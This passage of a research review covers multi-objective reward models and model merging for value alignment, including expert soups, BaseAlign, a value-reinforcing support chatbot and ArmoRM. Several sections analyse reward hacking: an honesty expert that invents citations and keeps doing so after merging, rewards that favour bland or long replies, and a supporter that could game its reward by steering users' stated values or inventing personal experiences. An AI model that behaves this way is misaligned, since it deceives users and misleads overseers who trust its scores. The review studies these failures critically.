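Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, found much worse failures when they merged experts in mathematics and code. As they gave the code expert a larger share, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from about 85% to below 50%. They also merged a model that reasons at length with one that answers directly, hoping that users could switch between the two modes. The merged model mostly behaved like whichever of the two had the larger share, regardless of the prompt.

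Kim and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they interpolated between the weights of experts that each performed well alone. They concluded that the experts had drifted into incompatible regions of parameter space, so they instead trained each expert on a mixture of data, for example 70% mathematics and 30% code. Merging these experts gave models that were good at both tasks across a wide range of coefficients. In a longer version of the method, each round merges the experts, uses the result as the new shared starting point, and adjusts each expert's mixture before training again.

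Rame and colleagues had seen no such breakdown, even when they doubled the length of training. But their experts had more in common, because they worked on the same task with different rewards and a KL penalty kept each one near the starting model. Value experts may fall somewhere in between, since Kim and colleagues tested skills, not values. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) also warns that if the experts differ too much, the merged policy can do badly on every objective.

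Training on mixtures is less convenient than the soup. The developer must again decide before training how much to train each expert on each value, and an expert trained without regard to the others may not combine well with them.

Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, searched for good coefficients by using a statistical model of past results to choose which mixture to test next. This did little better than random search when there was only one coefficient to set. It helped considerably more when different blocks of layers could have different coefficients, which gives the search more trade-offs to find.

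Connectivity can also hold for the scores a developer checks but fail for others. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports merging an image reward model with the model it was trained from. Accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed above a straight line between the two models' scores, but visual understanding fell below it. A soup of honesty and brevity experts could pass Hypothesis 1 on both rewards and still lose some other ability.

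### Why a learned exploit survives averaging

Each expert in a soup trains on a single reward, and little except the KL penalty discourages it from exploiting flaws in that reward. In joint training, the other rewards can cancel the gain from an exploit. For example, Mesgar and colleagues' chatbot repeated itself far less when its persona reward was combined with three other scores. In a soup, the other values enter only when the weights are mixed, after the expert has learned the exploit.

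Averaging then scales down everything the expert has learned by the same factor. If θ₀ is the shared starting model, the soup's parameters are

θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

If the change in the first expert, θ₁ − θ₀, consists of a useful part g and an exploit e, the soup contains λ₁g + λ₁e. Lowering λ₁ weakens both parts by the same factor, so no value of λ₁ removes the exploit and keeps the useful part.

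For example, an honesty reward model might reward citations without checking that the sources exist. Suppose the honesty expert invents a source in 80% of its replies and the helpfulness expert never does. Rame and colleagues show that when experts' parameters are close together, averaging them has nearly the same effect as averaging the experts' predictions. An equal mixture might then invent a source in about 40% of its replies.

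Testing either hypothesis would not reveal the problem, because both concern the scores used in training. The mixture could satisfy Hypothesis 1 on the honesty reward because it still invents sources. If the developer also uses that reward to choose the coefficients, they will favour mixtures that exploit it. Human ratings at this stage could expose the fault, but the developer would then have to use less of the honesty expert or retrain it.

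Rame and colleagues suggest that mixing weights could reduce the harm from some badly designed rewards, and their caption experiments give some support. When they mixed the weights of two models, each trained on a different word-overlap measure, the result often beat both models on measures that neither had trained on. Those measures were all imperfect measures of the same thing, similarity to human captions, so their errors could partly cancel. Honesty and brevity are different goals, so if a model trained for honesty invents sources, a model trained for brevity has learned nothing that would correct this.

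None of these merging studies trained an expert to exploit a known flaw and then measured how much of the exploit remained after averaging, so the closest support comes from related settings. Yang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe the spread of toxic parameters through merging as a critical barrier. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains how an exploit can pass through other kinds of pipeline, where a prompt makes it more common, selection by score amplifies it, and training on the selected replies makes it permanent. The paper recommends testing the combined policy even if someone has already tested every part.

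Merging inside the reward model is more promising, because it happens before any policy has learned the exploit. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a reward model with several expert subnetworks in each merged layer, which the researchers average into one after training. Averaging is meant to weaken quirks that only one subnetwork has learned. In their experiments, policies trained against the merged reward model showed less reward hacking than those trained against an ordinary one, as measured by a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model.

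## 2023–2025: Rewarding closeness to a value profile, and rewarding the user's own values

The coefficients of a merged model set how much each expert contributes, but they don't specify how much benevolence or security a reply should express. In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) proposed setting a target score for each of Schwartz's ten values, scoring replies on the same values, and rewarding replies for a small distance between their scores and the targets.

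### Value labels for 5,000 model replies

ValueNet's sentences described people's everyday lives, and each was labeled for only one value. Yao and colleagues wanted labels for all ten values on text written by chatbots. They sampled 2,500 adversarial questions from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with two model replies to each. GPT-4 judged whether each reply supported (+1), opposed (−1) or was unrelated to (0) each of 58 narrower items in Schwartz's theory. It did so under five prompts, including one that reordered the items and one that went through them one at a time. A majority vote settled each label, but where the five versions disagreed too much, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology decided. The item labels then gave a value vector for each reply.

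One of the questions was how much hitmen cost. The first reply said that hiring one is illegal and suggested getting help. It scored +1 on conformity, security and benevolence. The second listed prices and scored −1 on conformity and security but +1 on achievement. In this dataset, achievement largely means completing the task, even a harmful one.

Yao and colleagues then trained an evaluator to predict the vectors, one value at a time. The best version, built on Llama 2 7B, was right 83.2% of the time, but that average depends heavily on values that rarely come up. All five language models they tried scored between 93% and 96% on stimulation and hedonism, probably because "no connection" was nearly always the correct answer. The best version scored 63.0% on benevolence and 71.6% on security.

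### Distance from the target

The 2023 paper suggested using distance as a reward but did not train a chatbot with it. A 2024 version did, under the name BaseAlign. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, later modified the method and wrote the quantity to be minimized as

distance = sum over the values of |target − score|

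The policy trains with PPO, and its reward rises as the distance falls.

Yao and colleagues had listed three possible sources for a target: a group of people such as sociologists, survey data on a country's values, or a questionnaire that the individual user fills in. The researchers set BaseAlign's target by hand, without survey or questionnaire data. They gave 1 to achievement, security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and 0 to Schwartz's other five values. Four of the first five are the values that Yao and colleagues had found in most safe replies, so the target largely describes safety in Schwartz's terms, with achievement added.

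The two replies about hitmen show how the distance works:

| Value | Target | First reply | Difference | Second reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Conformity | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Benevolence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Universalism | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance | | | 2 | | 6 |

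BaseAlign also masked weak scores: if the evaluator scored a reply between −0.3 and 0.3 on a value, BaseAlign left that value out of the distance. Masking reduces the first reply's distance from 2 to 0 and the second's from 6 to 4. The first reply is still closer, but it now counts as a perfect match even though it expresses neither achievement nor universalism.

Taken literally, the rule also gives a perfect score to a reply that expresses no values. Every value score is under 0.3, so all of them are masked and the distance to the target is zero. Without the mask, it would be 5. Masking even penalizes small improvements. If a reply's universalism score rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the value is no longer masked and adds 0.6 to the distance. Ye and colleagues removed the mask and saw better alignment. They don't say why, but one plausible reason is that the masked reward favoured bland replies.

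A target might seem to protect against overoptimization, as the proxy points of Moskovitz and colleagues were meant to. But BaseAlign's scores run from −1 to 1, and nothing can overshoot a target of 1. With the hand-set target and no masking, the distance is

5 − (achievement + security + conformity + benevolence + universalism) + (the sizes of the other five scores)

For the five values the researchers wanted, this reward is an equally weighted sum of the evaluator's scores, so the policy always gains by raising them. According to published figures, the Llama 2 evaluator is also less accurate on those five values, averaging 76%, compared with 90% on the rest.

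The other five values have a target of 0, which trains the policy to avoid them rather than ignore them. A reply that encourages the user to make up their own mind might score 1 on self-direction, and it would then lose as much reward as a reply whose benevolence fell from 1 to 0. A developer who doesn't care about self-direction would have to leave it out of the sum.

### Learning the target from preferences

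Ye and colleagues replaced the hand-set target with one learned from about 16,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For each value, they looked for the number x that is near the scores of the preferred replies and far from those of the rejected ones:

x = the number that minimizes the sum over all pairs of (|x − preferred score| − |x − rejected score|)

They consider the learned target a close match to the hand-set one and take this as evidence that the method works. The two targets are identical for six of the ten values and differ by only 0.1 for stimulation and tradition, but hedonism went from 0 to 1 and achievement from 1 to 0, each a shift of half the scale. Under the learned target, the first reply about hitmen is 2.2 away and the second is 8.2 away. The gap between them grows from 4 to 6 because the second reply no longer gets credit for completing the task.

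The learned target of 1 for hedonism may be a product of the formula, since it seems odd that annotators would want as much hedonism as possible from a chatbot. The formula depends on which replies score higher and hardly at all on how much higher. Suppose there are just two pairs, with the preferred reply scoring 0.2 against 0.1 in one and 0.9 against 0.8 in the other. The sum is 0 at x = 0.2 and −0.2 at x = 0.9, so the learned target is 0.9, even though the preferred replies average 0.55 and lead by only 0.1. A small but consistent lead on hedonism could therefore have produced a target of 1. The learned targets show the direction in which preferred replies differ, not how much of each value people want.

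### Five values taken from chatbots' own text

Ye and colleagues also doubted that Schwartz's list of values, which describes people, was right for language models. They built another list with the psycho-lexical approach, which personality psychologists have used for decades. It assumes that the values that matter in a population show up in its language, so researchers collect words for values and then look for a structure among them.

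Here the language came from chatbots. Ye and colleagues gathered model outputs from four earlier projects and used other models to name the values behind them. Removing near-duplicates cut 1,183 distinct values to 123. They then measured these in 33 language models, each answering under 21 different system prompts, which gave 693 "subjects", and used principal component analysis to find values that rose and fell together. Five groups emerged:

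| Factor | Typical values | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | 0.72 |

The last column is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the values in a group have similar readings. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality tended to rise and fall together, and all three tended to fall as risk-taking rose. This opposition is much like those in Schwartz's circle.

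The list depends partly on Schwartz's refined theory of values, because 19 of the 21 system prompts told the model to act as an assistant that desires one of the values in that theory, such as obeying all rules or having an exciting life. Much of the variation between subjects therefore comes from models acting out Schwartz's values, and the five factors may describe how they play those roles.

On a common index of statistical fit, the five factors scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four higher-order groups and 0.23 for his ten values. All three fall well short of the 0.9 that researchers usually look for, and on a second index the five factors scored slightly worse than both of Schwartz's groupings. The comparison sorted the 123 new values into Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning, which puts his theory at a disadvantage. The factors predicted which of two models was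 safer 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the four groups and 74% for the ten values, but the margins of error (9 to 16 points) overlap.

The test that bears most directly on rewards trained a policy towards a target in each system. Higher is better in both columns:

| Values and target | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, original BaseAlign | −1.52 | 2.15 |
| Schwartz, learned target | −1.40 | 2.13 |
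| Five new values, learned target | −1.26 | 2.16 |

Besides changing the target in the second row, Ye and colleagues used a different evaluator, dropped the mask and stopped training once the reward levelled off, so any of these changes could explain the gain over the first row. The second and third rows are easier to compare because they share a method. The new values score 0.14 higher on harmlessness and 0.03 higher on helpfulness, but without error ranges or repeated runs, it's hard to know whether either difference is real.

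With the new values, the idea of a profile disappears altogether. The learned target is −1 for risk-taking and 1 for the other four, so every target lies at an end of the scale and the distance is simply

5 − (social responsibility + rule-following + self-competence + rationality − risk-taking)

Training to reduce it is the same as training on a fixed weighted sum with weights of equal size. One of those weights is questionable. According to the safety predictor, self-competence made models less safe, yet its target, which came from the preference data, was the maximum. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a broader limitation, that BaseAlign assumes a single target for everyone.

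### Counting the values a user expresses

BaseAlign scores the chatbot's own reply, whereas *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on what the other person says next. Its chatbot, the supporter, talks to people, called seekers, about everyday troubles such as a breakup or stress at work. The supporter receives a higher reward when the seeker goes on to express certain values.

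At each turn, two models trained on data from the Reddit forum r/offmychest assist the supporter, a version of Llama 3 8B. The first picks up to three target values from a list of 20, which combines Schwartz's refined theory with three other lists. It learned to do this by predicting which values a poster would express after a commenter's reply. The second writes a reference reply like those that drew out the target values on Reddit. The supporter then decides whether to use the reference and writes one sentence.

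To train the supporter, Kim and colleagues first had it imitate conversations written by GPT-4o-mini, then used DPO. At each turn the supporter wrote two replies, one that used the reference and one that didn't. GPT-4o-mini played the seeker and continued the conversation from both. The reward for the reply at turn t was

R = Σ γ^(k−1) × N(t+k), for k from 1 to h

where N(t+k) is how many of the target values a classifier detects in the seeker's message k turns later, h is how many turns ahead to look, and γ discounts later turns. The best settings were h = 3 and γ = 1, so the reward was a plain count over three turns. A pair entered the DPO data only if the two rewards differed by more than a threshold of 2.

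Suppose the seeker's next three messages contain 1, 2 and 1 target values after the first reply, and 0, 1 and 0 after the second. The rewards are 4 and 1, and the difference of 3 is large enough for DPO to train the supporter towards the first reply. With γ at 0.9, the rewards would be 3.61 and 0.90. All target values count equally, so the supporter gets the same reward whether the seeker mentions achievement in all three messages or mentions three different target values once each. Effects on the other 17 values don't change the reward.

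The classifier had won a 2023 competition on finding values in arguments, with an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.13 for guessing. That is good for a choice among 20 values, but the supporter trains on the classifier's mistakes too, and people in distress write differently from people arguing a case.

### Success rates and a near tie with positive emotion

Kim and colleagues checked how often the seeker expressed the target values within one, two or three turns. All three supporters received the same targets and references:

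| Supporter | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.681 | 0.728 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.688 | 0.728 | 0.751 |
| Trained supporter | 0.720 | 0.760 | 0.779 |

Training added three or four points to a rate that was already high. The untrained supporters may have done well partly because the targets are predictions of what people tend to say next, so some successes require no influence from the supporter. The test also left out any stretch of conversation in which the seeker said nothing positive. Kim and colleagues simulated the seekers, built each one's problem around a particular value, and discarded problems that reflected that value only weakly, so these seekers probably talked about values more readily than most people would.

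To test whether targeting values mattered, Kim and colleagues trained another supporter to improve the seeker's mood. GPT-4o-mini rated the seeker at each turn from −1 (feels worse) to 1 (problem solved), and the average of ten ratings replaced the count of values. GPT-4o-mini then compared conversations from the two supporters. The emotion-trained supporter won 49% of comparisons on how much the seeker explored and strengthened positive values, and 51% on how much the supporter helped the seeker do so.

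On a test designed to measure value reinforcement, rewarding specific values worked no better than rewarding the single quality of positive emotion. The value-trained supporter was rated slightly higher for overall support (4.87 against 4.82 out of 5) and left seekers with less negative emotion (1.75 against 1.86, where 1 is the lowest), but neither difference was statistically significant.

The choice of settings also favors the value-trained version. Kim and colleagues tried eight combinations of horizon, discount and threshold on this supporter and used the best one's scores in their main comparison. The other seven left negative emotion between 1.86 and 1.93, no better than the supporter's 1.86 before any DPO. Testing the best combination on new seekers would show whether it is really better or scored best by chance.

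### Long replies and invented experiences

One rival, a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on counselling conversations called Llama-Psych8k, beat the trained supporter on the value test. It won 62% of the comparisons about the supporter's contribution, but only 49% of those about the seeker. Its turns averaged 73 words, compared with 20 to 25 for the other models. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to the amount of value-related content in such long replies. The therapists who reviewed the conversations concluded that GPT-4o-mini tended to favour Llama-Psych8k.

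The gap between the two percentages would be expected if the judge rewarded talk about values. A long reply can mention family, ambition and self-acceptance, which looks like good work by the supporter even if the seeker is unmoved. On 60 examples, Kim and colleagues found that the judge's ratings of individual conversations correlated with the therapists' at only 0.41 for the supporter and 0.33 for the seeker. A policy trained directly on this judge could easily exploit it by writing more.

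Because the reward counts values in the seeker's messages, the supporter can't raise its score by expressing those values itself. It could still raise the count by telling seekers which values they show and waiting for them to agree, or by asking questions that have only one decent answer. The supporter is prompted not to mention the target values directly, but the reward doesn't enforce this. DPO reduces the risk somewhat because the supporter learns from pairs of fairly ordinary replies rather than searching freely for whatever raises the count.

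The supporter learned one questionable behavior from Reddit, where commenters often comfort a poster by describing something similar that happened to them. A chatbot has to invent such experiences. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may make some users uncomfortable, and they tested two alternatives. Switching to another strategy and presenting the stories as other people's each cut the overall rating from 4.87 to 4.70. But a version that learned from therapy-style conversations instead of Reddit also scored 4.87 overall, with far less sharing of experiences (2.72 out of 5, down from 3.85). Invented experiences therefore don't seem necessary for a high rating, at least when GPT-4o-mini is the rater.

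### Should a chatbot try to change what people say they value?

This method rewards the chatbot for a change in the user, whereas most rewards are based on the quality of the reply. The prompt instructs the chatbot to pursue that change without naming the values it is aiming for. A person who came for comfort after losing a job might leave talking about ambition because a model had predicted that people in their position often do. The same reward would work with any list of target values, including ones that suit the operator better than the user.

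Kim and colleagues base their case on psychotherapy. In acceptance and commitment therapy, for example, therapists help people work out what matters to them and commit to goals that fit, so that they live well and don't merely feel better. They argue that mood is a shallower measure. Their emotion classifier gave a polite "Thank you" a positivity score of 0.758, but gave 0.583 to a message that showed real willingness to change while admitting it wouldn't be easy. They also cite research linking exercises in which people affirm their values to long-term benefits such as better school results.

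They also offer some evidence from real conversations. In a collection of support chats between crowd workers, seekers whose distress fell sharply expressed an average of 7.9 positive values in their last four messages, compared with 6.5 for those who improved less. But the researchers counted a value only if the message containing it was positive, and people who feel better write more positive messages, so the difference could exist even if talking about values did nothing to help.

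The comparison with therapy is also weakest in how the target values are chosen, which is what matters most for consent. A therapist asks which values a person holds, whereas this system infers its targets from what strangers on Reddit later said. The two clinical psychologists who assessed the conversations, both co-authors of the paper, liked how the supporter acknowledged people's difficulties and pointed out their strengths. They also recommended that it learn more about each person's circumstances and encourage people to explain in their own words what a value means to them.

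The main evaluation used 120 simulated help-seekers and excluded conversations that had not finished within 20 turns. Human judges found the simulated messages about as natural as real ones, or more so, but this does not show that the simulated seekers respond to persuasion as people would. Kim and colleagues argue for rewarding values over mood mainly because the benefits last, but they acknowledge that they have not tested long-term effects. Their simulated seekers could not provide such a test because the simulation ends with the conversation.

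## 2024: Nineteen scores and a learned gate

BaseAlign used one target for every prompt, and fixed weights have the same limitation. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to set the weights for each prompt. Their reward model, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), gives each reply 19 scores. Training it to do this required data that rate each reply on several attributes, which two datasets from 2023 supplied.

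### Ratings in place of comparisons

To build the first dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used an NVIDIA model to write four replies to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 annotators in the United States rated the replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (amount of detail). After quality checks, 37,120 rated replies remained. The annotators rated each reply on its own, so their work grew in proportion to the number of replies, rather than with its square as it would if they had compared every pair.

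Helpfulness correlated with correctness at 0.85, coherence at 0.63, verbosity at 0.26 and complexity at 0.24. Together the four attributes accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounted for 72.7% (the square of its correlation), so the other three added almost nothing.

Wang, Dong and colleagues used the ratings without reinforcement learning. They trained a network with nine heads to predict attributes, labelled example conversations with its predictions, and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B to write replies that match requested ratings, such as 4 for correctness and 0 for toxicity.

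In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with GPT-4. They collected 63,967 instructions and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 rated the four replies together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also gave each reply an overall score in a separate step.

Cui and colleagues then compared reward models trained on the two kinds of rating. The model trained on the average of the four narrow ratings agreed with people's choices 71.0% of the time across four test sets, and the one trained on the overall score agreed 69.9% of the time. About three quarters of that difference came from one test set. GPT-4 saw the replies side by side only when it gave the narrow ratings, which Cui and colleagues offer as a second explanation for the gain. Both reward models produced only one score, because the narrow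 ratings were averaged before training.

Developers often convert such ratings into pairs of better and worse replies to fit a Bradley-Terry model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues object that a pair rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. The label also doesn't record which attribute made one reply better, or whether both replies were good. In the guidelines for NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), a correctness rating of 3 allows some missing information but nothing misleading, while a 2 means the reply mixes correct and incorrect information. Choosing a 4 over a 3 is therefore a different judgement from choosing a 3 over a 2, but both produce the same pairwise label.

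### Stage one: 19 linear heads

ArmoRM starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that four of its five developers had earlier helped to train as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues removed its output layer and froze the rest. Given a prompt x and a reply y, the frozen network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, the features f(x, y), at the last token. Each head multiplies the features by its own 4,096 weights and adds up the products. Training chooses the weights W that minimize

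average of ‖Wᵀf(x, y) − r‖²

where r is the list of ratings for that reply. The ratings came from these datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability of code |
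| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Score against a rubric |
| Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| OpenOrca | 13,000 | Rating by a language-model judge |

An eighth dataset, with 2,400 mathematics examples, shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following head. Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled all the ratings from 0 to 1, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. They kept near-duplicate heads separate, such as the two for helpfulness, because different judges had followed different guidelines. Most examples have ratings for only a few heads, and the loss omits missing ratings.

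Because the features are frozen, the squared error splits into 19 separate regressions, so no head benefits from another head's data. A standard solver could fit them on an ordinary processor. The heads can use only the features the backbone learned while training on overall preferences. If those features don't separate honest uncertainty from vagueness, more honesty ratings won't help the honesty head tell them apart.

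Absolute ratings make the scores easier to add. A Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero, whereas 0.75 on HelpSteer's helpfulness head corresponds to a 3 on the annotators' scale. But the same score may mean something different when the ratings come from GPT-4 rather than people.

### Stage two: a gate that reads only the prompt

The gate is a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 6.3 million parameters. Its input is f(x), the backbone's features at the last token of the prompt. A softmax function turns its 19 outputs into weights gᵢ(x) that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

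R = Σ gᵢ(x) × r′ᵢ

where r′ᵢ is head i's score after a correction for verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the backbone and heads frozen and trained the gate on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, with the loss

−log [1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(chosen) − R(rejected))))]

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a scaling factor β, which starts at 100 and changes during training. It is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. Without the scaling factor, a gap of 0.02 between two replies' scores would mean a 50.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. At β = 100, the same gap means an 88% chance.

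Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so they get the same weights, and the difference between their overall scores is the weighted sum of their differences on each head. Training therefore shifts weight towards the heads that agreed with the annotators on similar prompts. Meta tagged risky prompts for Llama 2's switch, but the gate works without such tags. The policy can't change the weights by rewording its current reply, although its earlier replies in a longer conversation are part of the prompt and can affect them.

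### The verbosity correction

Most of the heads tend to score verbose replies higher. The gate can't offset this by giving verbosity a negative weight, because softmax doesn't allow one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore adjusted every head before mixing:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity)

They set each λᵢ so that, across the replies in UltraFeedback, the adjusted score has zero rank correlation with the verbosity score. (With ordinary correlation, λᵢ would be the slope of a straight line predicting head i from verbosity.) Putting the adjustment into the formula for R gives

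R = Σ gᵢ(x) rᵢ − (Σ gᵢ(x) λᵢ) × r(verbosity)

so verbosity can end up with a negative weight after all, one that depends on which heads the gate favours. The verbosity head itself has a λ of 1 and cancels out.

The correction removes a correlation with the verbosity head, which predicts annotators' ratings of detail rather than a word count. Padding that doesn't raise this head's score therefore goes unpenalized. Some of the correlation may also be justified. HelpSteer's annotators gave somewhat higher helpfulness ratings to more verbose replies, and Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that long replies often contain more relevant information. Zero correlation on each head doesn't guarantee zero correlation in the mixture, because the weights vary. If prompts that call for long answers also shift weight to heads with generally high scores, long replies will still score higher on average.

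### A risky prompt and a mathematical one

Suppose a reward model has heads for helpfulness, correctness and safety, with λ at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, plus a verbosity head used only for the correction. One user asks which household chemicals produce a poisonous gas. The first reply is a detailed recipe, and the second briefly explains which products to keep apart. Another user asks for the solution to an equation and gets either a short answer or the same answer with a page of padding. The numbers are invented, and the arrows show each score before and after the correction.

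| | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for the risky prompt | – | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | |
| Recipe | 0.8 | 0.9 → 0.50 | 0.9 → 0.66 | 0.1 → 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Brief warning | 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.30 | 0.7 → 0.58 | 0.9 → 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Weights for the mathematical prompt | – | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | |
| Short solution | 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.50 | 0.7 → 0.64 | 0.9 → 0.88 | 0.61 |
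| Padded solution | 0.8 | 0.8 → 0.40 | 0.8 → 0.56 | 0.8 → 0.72 | 0.52 |

The recipe scores 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.66 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.18. It loses the first comparison because of the gate, since with the mathematical prompt's weights it would win by 0.58 to 0.51. Without the correction, the padded solution would win the second comparison by 0.80 to 0.68. But the correction would have taken off just as many points if the extra page had contained a proof that the student needed and the heads had given the solution the same scores.

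### RewardBench in 2024

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used test of reward models. It contains prompts with one better and one worse reply, and a model passes an item if it scores the better reply higher, so guessing earns 50%. Wang, Xiong and colleagues reported these results, in which the older test sets (the last column) count half:

| Model | Overall | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Chat | Older sets |
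|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 89.3 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 91.5 | 95.8 | 67.4 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 89.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 92.2 | 96.9 | 74.3 |
| Pairwise preference model, 8B | 85.7 | 65.8 | 94.7 | 89.7 | 98.3 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 84.2 | 74.3 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 95.3 | 70.9 |
| Bradley-Terry model, 8B | 83.6 | 65.1 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 99.4 | 74.9 |

ArmoRM scored within 0.3 points of another multi-attribute model more than 40 times its size. It beat the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone by 5.4 points. Nearly all of that gain came from hard chat (up 11.7 points) and reasoning (up 10.9), while the ordinary chat score fell slightly.

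Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit the design of the heads and the gate for ArmoRM's results. But ArmoRM was also trained on more than half a million rated examples and a million pairs beyond its backbone's training data, including 80,000 pairs about mathematical reasoning and 50,000 about code. The pairwise preference model, which takes two replies together as input and has no separate scores, had already gained 8.3 points on reasoning with the same base model.

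The ArmoRM paper includes no ablation, a test that removes one part of a model to see what it contributes. One such test would take little compute. Each head is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 features, so any fixed mixture of the heads is also a single weighted sum of those features, which is what the output layer of a Bradley-Terry model computes. Training one such layer on the million pairs used to train the gate would show how much of the gain comes from the data. Any further gain from ArmoRM would have to come from changing the weights between prompts.

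### Standing on newer benchmarks

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) still tests ArmoRM, but newer reward models have overtaken ArmoRM. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own models on seven benchmarks. All three models in this table have about 8 billion parameters, and both Skywork models produce a single score.

| Benchmark | ArmoRM | Skywork-Reward v0.2 (2024) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) |
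|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4 | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 71.8 | 84.1 |
| PPE, human preference | 60.6 | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.6 | 62.5 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 66.6 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 69.2 | 64.7 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 59.7 | 62.9 | 80.0 |
| Average | 67.4 | 69.1 | 85.8 |

The older Skywork model was trained on only 80,000 carefully chosen pairs and still had the higher average score, though it started from a newer version of Llama. The newer Skywork model used the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million pairs that people and language models had checked. Even the smallest model in its series, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality and quantity of the data, and their tests support this, since adding millions of unchecked pairs barely helped.

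ArmoRM was not especially good at judging safety, despite having a dedicated safety head. In the harmlessness results of *RMB* (2024), it scored lower than an earlier version of the 2024 Skywork model in every category of harm. In its worst category, it picked the better reply in 51.1% of pairs, close to chance, compared with 73.2% for Skywork.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original because the model must pick one good reply out of four, so guessing scores only 25% in most domains. It covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the published results, the single-score Skywork-Reward-V2 led with 84.1. Two versions of LMUnit, a language model that judges replies against written criteria, came second and third with 82.1 and 80.5.

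The models closest to ArmoRM's design scored lower. QRM, which predicts a range of likely values for each attribute and combines them with a gate, scored 76.7, against 75.3 for the single-score Skywork model of the same size. That lead did not carry over to other tests. Liu and colleagues found that no modified version of that Skywork model beat the original on average, though they caution that this covers only one family of models. As of mid-2025, a model did not need separate numerical scores to get a top result, and it was not clear that they helped.

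But a high rank doesn't guarantee a good training signal. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. One that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2, but started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than the policy, raised the policy's average on nine tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5. Another scored 55.6 but started from the same model as the policy, and it raised the average to 60.7. So ArmoRM's low rank is weak evidence about the policies it would produce.

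### Whether readable components prevent reward hacking

Wang, Xiong and colleagues say they use separate scores mainly to make the reward interpretable. If 60% of a reply's score came from its length, a developer could see this and base the score entirely on helpfulness instead. They hope this will help prevent reward hacking, but they did not train a policy on ArmoRM to test it.

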